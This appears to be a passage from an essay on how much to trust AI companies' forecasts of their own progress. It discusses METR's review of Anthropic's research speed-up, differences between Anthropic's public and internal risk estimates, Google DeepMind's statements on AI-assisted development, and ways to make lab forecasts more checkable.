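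Todd's rule is harder to apply to longer forecasts. An event predicted to happen in six months that takes 18 is 12 months late, and has also taken three times as long as predicted. If the delay is about a year however far ahead the forecast looks, a lab leader's "five years" means up to six. If the delay grows in proportion to the forecast's length, it means up to fifteen. Forecasts whose dates have passed can't show which is right, because nearly all of them looked only a year or so ahead.

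### How fast is Anthropic improving its models?

A lab that reports how quickly its own research is moving doesn't have to predict anything, and it has better data than anyone else. Its reports can still be wrong, and readers use them to judge how soon the next advance will come.

METR's investigation of Anthropic ran from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and took the equivalent of about two and a half people working full-time. METR interviewed about fifteen staff members and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment except free use of Anthropic's models, mostly for data analysis. It disclosed that Anthropic had offered a job to one team member, who declined it, and that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect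 its future access to companies.

Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025. The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into a single score. How much faster the score is rising depends on the analysis:

| Analysis | Speed compared with the earlier rate |
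|---|---|
| METR's main estimate | 1.9 times |
| 95% confidence interval for that estimate | 1.5 to 2.8 |
| Other reasonable ways of analysing the tests | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 |

The confidence interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, as Brinsa points out, so the real uncertainty is larger. Anthropic may also have had a slow period before late 2025, which would make the later increase look larger than it was. METR would not have been surprised by a true figure near 1.3 or 3. If the true figure is 1.3, Greenblatt's cautious forecast could still be right.

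METR was confident that faster growth in the computing power used to train models had not caused the speed-up. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration, though other factors probably mattered a good deal in late 2025. On those figures, AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.8 times its old level. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

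News reports were less careful about what had doubled. Scripps News wrote in *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) that Anthropic was developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year before, but didn't mention that the figure applied only to well-specified tasks. Similarly, the phrase "doubling every 100 days" was once repeated without mentioning that UUNET was talking about its own network's capacity.

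### Why researchers feel faster than their company

In informal Slack polls, Anthropic's staff estimated that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their work. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence. Even if researchers do work 12 times faster, their company could well be improving its models only twice as fast.

Cotra, who had not seen the redacted evidence, shows how. Better models come from more training compute as well as from better methods. If compute keeps growing at its old rate, the improvement in methods has to speed up by more than the overall pace, and Cotra allows for two to three times. New methods in turn require both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. Cotra assumes for simplicity that the two matter equally, which gives:

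speed of finding new methods = √(labour × computing power for experiments)

With the same computing power, researchers have to do four times the work to double the rate at which they find methods, and nine times the work to triple it. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so Cotra raises the requirement to about ten times the work, close to what staff reported. The estimate is rough because it depends heavily on the balance between labour and computing power.

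An Anthropic manager who judged the company's progress by how fast colleagues felt they were working would overestimate it about sixfold, so insiders' impressions are not a reliable guide. Lab leaders hear such impressions every day, which may be one reason their forecasts predict advances too soon, even when they have no wish to impress investors.

### What Anthropic told the public in August

Anthropic gave a more cautious estimate in its public risk report of August 2026, writing that AI had greatly sped up its research but had not yet doubled the pace. METR also read a private version and could compare the two, which outsiders can almost never do.

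According to Brinsa, Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just below two, and the company thought this was more likely too high than too low. But Anthropic added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

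The public wording matched Anthropic's best estimate but left out how close that estimate was to two, the level at which the company's safety policy called for extra precautions. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that catastrophic risks from the models of 15 July were low, but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Anthropic declared that it had met the threshold in November.

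This difference between the internal and published views made progress look slower than it may have been. A company trying to excite investors before a share sale would have made progress look faster. Anthropic had a reason to stay below the threshold, because crossing it meant more work, but an engineer unsure whether a figure is 1.9 or 2.1 may also have an honest reason to wait.

In its May review, METR (2026) criticised Anthropic's earlier risk report, from February, for a similar kind of caution. METR argued that the company's staff survey provided little evidence about risk, partly because the sample was small and people find it hard to answer such questions accurately. It also thought Anthropic had overlooked the chance that AI would substantially speed up research well before it could do all of it, and later estimated that this had happened.

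Anthropic's other statements don't suggest it was hiding the trend altogether. In the August report, it disclosed signs of acceleration and a more powerful model that it didn't plan to release, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic put the speed-up at 1.5 times or more in a technical report on its model Claude Opus 5.5, about six weeks before METR published.

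Outsiders would have struggled to see the change. Mowshowitz observes that someone looking only at Anthropic's released models could argue that there was a single jump and no lasting change in pace. That argument is much harder to defend when the unreleased models are included.

Readers can't properly check METR's conclusion either, because of the redactions. The material METR saw but couldn't describe included intermediate measures of progress, estimates of how fast Anthropic's methods were improving, and details of possible bottlenecks. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, acknowledged this drawback. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions and wrote that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, "but it's hard to say exactly how much".

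METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so publishing it might not have ended the argument. METR was still in a much better position than the British officials who reviewed the Post Office's telephone exchange model from written descriptions, because METR saw the data and questioned the people who produced it. It neither requested nor received access to the unreleased models.

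### Did Google DeepMind contradict itself?

In October 2026, by contrast, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D". It also found that AI was automating some parts of the work but people remained involved.

On 29 November the *Financial Times* published an interview with Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu. According to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026), he called recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors, a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities. He also credited it with the faster launch schedule. Faisal's *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (2026) notes that Google had released four Gemini 4 models between 13 October and 18 November. Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind advances in recursive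 AI self-improvement* (2026) reports that AI agents now control part of the computing power the lab uses to develop Gemini.

Both statements can be true, because one is about the speed of progress and the other is about its cause. Suppose a lab's models improve by 10 points in 2025, when people do all the research, and by 10 points again in 2026, when AI does 40% of it. AI was a major factor in the 2026 gains, but progress was no faster than in 2025. This could happen if good ideas were getting harder to find and the lab needed AI's help to keep the same pace.

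The speed of the launches isn't conclusive either. The four models released in five weeks may be versions of one advance that differ in price and speed, and a lab can release models faster without improving them faster. Kavukcuoglu spoke nearly seven weeks after the first of them, Argon, was released, so he may have had newer results in mind. He did not claim that AI was improving itself without people.

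But the explanations differ for Argon, which had scored above the lab's previous trend. In October, Google attributed this to more computing power and investment in its organisation, according to Decrypt, a technology news site. In November, Kavukcuoglu gave AI much of the credit for the whole series of models. Both accounts could be true if AI helped the lab use its extra computing power well, but neither includes a figure for how much slower the work would have been without AI.

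The audiences also differed. "No significant acceleration" reassures the regulators and safety researchers who read a safety report, while a lab whose AI helps build better AI appeals to the investors who read the *Financial Times*. You would expect this difference from a company that tailors its message to its audience, but two statements from one company are too few to show a habit. Google could test the innocent explanation by publishing scores for the three later Gemini 4 models on the same internal index. If the scores follow the old trend, the safety report was right about the pace, and Kavukcuoglu was describing a change in who does the work.

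### Forecasts that are not yet due

The boldest forecasts, about AGI and fully automated research, can't be judged yet, but readers can check whether the predicted dates keep getting later. Hassabis's and Amodei's dates have stayed about the same. In January 2025 Hassabis thought AGI was probably three to five years away, or 2028 to 2030. In October 2026 he expected it in two to three years, or late 2028 to late 2029. In January 2025 Amodei expected powerful capabilities within two to three years, and a year later he thought powerful AI might be one to two years away.

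Forecasts that aren't slipping are a mildly good sign, and a better one than BT's timeline, in which the date when computers would write most of their own software slipped by more than a decade. But they show only that nothing so far has persuaded the forecasters to change their minds.

In May 2026, Jack Clark of Anthropic estimated a more than 60% chance that AI would be able to carry out AI research entirely by itself by the end of 2028, according to X-Risk Daily's *Anthropic co-founder predicts 60%+ chance of fully automated AI R&D* (2026). This one outcome won't show whether 60% was the right figure, because Clark also allowed a nearly 40% chance that it wouldn't happen. Judging his probabilities would require dozens of such forecasts from him, with rules for settling each one.

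## How much should a reader trust a company's forecast of its own technology?

A student choosing a degree this year has to decide how seriously to take Jack Clark's forecast about automated AI research before finding out in 2029 whether he was right. The student could ignore such forecasts because the labs profit when people believe them, trust them because the labs can see work that nobody else has seen, or use them after correcting for their usual error.

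### Ignoring the labs

In *Is AI progress slowing down?*, Narayanan, Ströbl and Kapoor make a forceful case for ignoring insiders. They wrote in December 2024, just after several industry figures stopped promising that ever-larger models would keep bringing progress. One was Ilya Sutskever, who had an incentive to promote larger models while he was at OpenAI because the company needed to raise money. By late 2024 he ran a start-up with far less capital and was saying that the age of scaling had passed. His view changed when his interests did, but the evidence may have persuaded him, since news had also come out that three labs were having trouble with their next models.

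They also doubt that insiders know much more than anyone else. Several companies are close to the state of the art and some release their models openly, so a lab's lead is "at most a few months", which matters little in a three-year forecast. Universities have as much technical expertise as the companies, and extending a trend requires little of it. Engineers also tend to overlook business and social obstacles, as many wrong forecasts about self-driving cars show.

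Some evidence supports the point about expertise. In 2022, 169 superforecasters and subject experts made predictions about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. The two groups were about equally accurate on the 38 questions that had answers by mid-2025, according to *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. But these were experts in general, not people with access to unreleased AI models.

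The case for ignoring the labs' forecasts is weaker now than it was in 2024. Narayanan and colleagues suggested a systematic check of insiders' past predictions. Todd has since come closest to doing so, and found that lab leaders did better than most outsiders.

A lead of a few months also helps much more with a short forecast than with a long one. Suppose a lab has finished a model that it will release in four months, and its chief executive predicts what public models will do in six months. The lead covers two-thirds of that period, but it would cover only one-fifteenth of a five-year forecast. The labs' forecasts that outsiders can score mostly looked about a year ahead, so much of their accuracy may come from this head start. Their accuracy is therefore much weaker evidence about the labs' forecasts of AGI.

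Readers who ignore the labs' forecasts have to rely on someone else, who may also have something to sell. For example, a company that sells an independent index of AI progress gains customers when people distrust the labs.

### Trusting the labs

If you wanted to know how fast cars will be in five years, you would probably ask a carmaker, because it has engines on test that nobody else has driven. Carmakers might exaggerate to win subsidies, which is a reason to adjust their answer and perhaps to ask their technicians off the record instead. It isn't a reason to ignore the industry, since asking the technicians also relies on people inside the company knowing more than outsiders.

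Supporters of this position also note that Anthropic has committed to buying about six times as much computing power as its cash would cover, which would be reckless if its managers privately expected progress to stop. They add that investors have more reason than newspaper readers to check a lab's claims, and that a lab may find it harder to raise money again if it keeps missing its forecast dates.

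A company's spending shows that it believes its forecast, but the forecast can still be wrong. AT&T spent $500 million on the Picturephone, which failed commercially. Investors in an AI lab don't even have to believe its AGI forecast. They need its revenue to grow, which could happen through sales of programming tools even if AGI doesn't arrive until 2045.

### Using the forecasts after a correction

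*Shrinking AGI timelines*, a March 2025 article from the careers advice charity 80,000 Hours, took a middle position on lab leaders' forecasts. It argued that lab leaders need to raise money and wouldn't be running AI labs if they weren't optimistic, but that they also know the most about the next models and had been among the most accurate about recent progress. Its guess was that AGI would come later than they expected, "but maybe only by a few years".

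80,000 Hours' main argument for listening to the labs is that other forecasters have faults too. AI researchers surveyed in 2022 did not expect AI to be able to write simple Python programs until about 2027, but it could certainly do so by 2024. One group of superforecasters made its AGI forecasts in 2022, before ChatGPT came out, and knew less about AI than a second group, Samotsvety. But Samotsvety's members, like forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus, seem to be unusually interested in AI, which may make their dates too early. 80,000 Hours therefore gave some weight to every group.

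Outsiders' forecasts have since moved closer to the labs'. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. The vast majority of the panel's forecasts fell far short of lab leaders' warnings about imminent superintelligence. AI apparently solved such a problem in September 2026, which is consistent with the panel's forecast, though few of its readers would have expected it so soon. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that by spring 2026 experts and superforecasters both expected AI to have more impact than they had nine months earlier.

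The FCC did something similar with the telephone companies' sponsored forecasts, accepting shorter equipment lives only where the companies' own retirements supported them.

### How far should a forecast move an estimate?

An example with invented numbers shows how the correction works. Suppose a reader expects a technology in 2036, with a standard deviation of 6 years, so that there is roughly a two-in-three chance of it arriving between 2030 and 2042. A lab then forecasts 2029. If the errors follow normal distributions, the reader should combine the two dates like this:

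new estimate = 2036 + w × (corrected forecast − 2036)

w = 6² / (6² + variance of the forecast's error)

The weight w that the reader gives the forecast is close to 1 if the forecast is much more precise than the reader's own estimate, and close to 0 if it is much less precise. The result depends on what the reader assumes about the lab.

| Assumption about the lab | Corrected forecast | Variance of error | w | New estimate |
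|---|---|---|---|---|
| No bias, error of 4 years | 2029 | 4² = 16 | 0.69 | About 2031 |
| 3 years early on average, give or take 2 | 2032 | 4² + 2² = 20 | 0.64 | About 2033 |
| Would say 2029 whatever it believed | None | – | 0 | 2036 |

Here, not knowing the exact size of the bias lowers the weight only from 0.69 to 0.64. Whether the lab's forecast responds to evidence at all matters far more. A reader who, after hearing the forecast, thinks the last two rows are equally likely would average them and expect the technology in about 2035.

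One way to judge a company's forecast is to see whether the predicted wait ever changes. Elon Musk has predicted almost every year since 2015 that Tesla's cars would drive themselves within about a year, so a buyer learns very little from hearing it again. Demis Hassabis shortened his forecast for AGI from "as soon as 10 years" in autumn 2024 to three to five years in January 2025, and has kept to roughly the same calendar dates since. He made the change just after AI had made large gains in reasoning, which were a good reason to expect AGI sooner but also made it a good time to attract investors.

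Agreement between labs adds less evidence when their forecasts share a bias. Suppose two more labs also forecast 2029. A reader who took all three forecasts at face value and assumed that their errors were independent would now expect the technology in about 2030. But if all three share the bias in the second row, the estimate moves only from 2033.4 to 2032.8, because averaging reduces only the errors that differ between labs.

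Readers can also count a lab's forecast twice. If the 2036 estimate came from a newspaper article that already took the labs' dates into account, readers should adjust it less than the table shows.

### What carries over from telephones and oil

Companies tend to make their best forecasts about things they can build themselves, as OpenAI can with its AI research intern. AT&T and Ericsson made their worst forecasts about what customers would do, which AI labs don't control either.

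So far, AI revenue has grown faster than even some enthusiasts expected. *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid progress, put the largest AI company's annual revenue at $38 billion in September 2026, while Todd puts Anthropic's actual figure at around $65 billion. Narayanan and colleagues had thought it might take a decade or more to build products that made full use of 2024's AI. They could still be right, because companies can spend heavily on a tool without using it well.

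AI labs also find out much sooner whether their forecasts were right. ExxonMobil's 2005 outlook ran to 2030, by which time many of the people who wrote it will have retired, whereas Dario Amodei's forecast about code could be checked within six months. Fast results let readers measure a lab's usual error, and give the lab a reason to be careful if someone is tracking its record. This helps less with AGI, because that forecast can come true only once, and by then it will be too late for a student to choose another degree.

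AI labs have competitors, unlike the Post Office when its planners forecast demand for the Viewphone, and a rival can sometimes expose an exaggeration. But a rival has little reason to correct an error that makes the whole industry look more promising. Level 3, for example, repeated the claim that internet traffic was doubling every few months.

The biggest difference from the older cases is that outsiders can test the product. Anyone can pay to use a released AI model and set it tasks, and METR does this regularly. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that public models' abilities relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure. Even a perfect test of today's models would only give a forecaster a better starting point, and the labs' newest models may not be public.

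AI labs also warn people about their own products, whereas Exxon publicly emphasised uncertainty about a danger its scientists had described to managers. If a tobacco company had announced in the 1950s that cigarettes cause cancer, people would have had good reason to believe it, because the announcement would have hurt sales.

A warning from an AI lab is harder to interpret, because a machine that could threaten humanity would also be very capable. *AGI Hype* argues that anyone with a stake in the industry has a reason to support policies focused on AGI. Fear of AGI often increases support for regulation, but governments also come to see AGI as a strategic asset in a race with other countries and give safety a lower priority. The argument is plausible, but a critic could use it to treat any warning as marketing.

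When a lab warns that its AI may be dangerous and will arrive in two years, the claim about danger deserves some extra weight because it can drive away customers and invite regulation. The timeline deserves no extra weight because it may attract investors. A warning is also more credible if the lab gives something up by making it, as Anthropic did with its declaration about its threshold.

### What would make the forecasts easier to trust?

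Resolution criteria, the rules fixed in advance for deciding whether a forecast came true, are probably the easiest remedy. Without them, even claims about the present can be hard to interpret. Anthropic wrote that a fourfold gain in productivity from its model Mythos was consistent with its own experience. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* examines what that might mean. On one straightforward reading, Anthropic would be equally happy to give up AI if its technical staff could instead do four hours' work in every hour, including meetings and thinking. The post calls a gain of that kind very unlikely, whereas a fourfold increase in code would be much easier to believe.

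A lab needs only a few hours to write criteria for judging its forecast, but those criteria could then show clearly that the lab was wrong. They can also fail to capture the ability being forecast, since an AI might complete ten listed tasks and still be a poor research intern. The Forecasting Research Institute publishes the details of the questions it asks its panel, which includes industry leaders.

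Probabilities would show how confident a lab is, unlike words such as "possibly" and "may". Clark and Shane Legg already give them. But even dozens of forecasts are only a rough check on whether the probabilities are accurate. If someone gives 50 independent events a 60% chance each, about 30 should happen, but anything from 23 to 37 would be unsurprising. So 50 forecasts can't reliably show whether the events really had a 60% chance or a 70% chance.

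A public record of past forecasts would let readers estimate the bias in the worked example instead of inventing it. The State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, has graded 69 of its predictions as 33 hits, 13 partial successes and 23 misses. It gives itself 57% by counting each partial success as half, and readers can work out from the same counts that full hits alone make up 48%. BT's claim of 80 to 90% couldn't be checked this way. A forecaster can still improve the score by choosing easy questions, though the report says it prefers predictions that are "wrong in an informative way".

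Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, did something similar for the scenario they helped to write. They estimated that numerical measures of AI had progressed at about 65% of the pace in the scenario, and later revised this to about 75%. At 65%, something the scenario placed two years away would take about three. They also disclosed that averaging the individual predictions, instead of first grouping them into categories, would have given a more flattering original result of 75%. Neither this assessment nor the State of AI Report comes from an AI lab, but a lab could publish the same kind of record with a few days' work, though doing so would cause it some embarrassment.

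Outside access to internal evidence could reveal more than any of these, because an evaluator can compare a lab's public statements with its internal ones. METR's assessment of Anthropic took about 28 person-weeks, which is little work for a company that size. The larger drawback is the risk of helping competitors, which labs use to justify keeping some control over what evaluators publish.

How much readers can trust an outside review depends partly on the company's power to block or redact it. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, explain that Anthropic could have vetoed their review for METR entirely. Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers didn't change their conclusions. But if a lab vetoed the two harshest of ten reviews, readers would see eight fairly favourable ones and might never learn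 about the others. For the assessment published in November, Anthropic could redact any non-public information, but METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether the findings depended on the missing material. This is better for readers because they at least know that something is missing.

A lab could also give an evaluator its internal forecasts, each marked with the date it was made, and let the evaluator publish them two years later with the outcomes. By then the forecasts would be of little use to a competitor, and readers could compare them with the lab's published forecasts on many questions.

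The remaining remedy is to let forecasting staff publish without approval from the communications department. Readers would then see the kind of unwelcome findings that Tom Cunningham's colleagues said OpenAI had become reluctant to release. The company would lose some control over its secrets and legal risks, and mistaken reports would sometimes appear under its name. Anthropic has taken a partial step by keeping its institute separate from its policy team, but a separate team can still need permission to publish.

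By law, the US Energy Information Administration doesn't need approval from any other government official for its forecasts. It still badly underestimated wind power, so a lab that protected its forecasters in the same way could expect fewer slanted forecasts, but not necessarily accurate ones.
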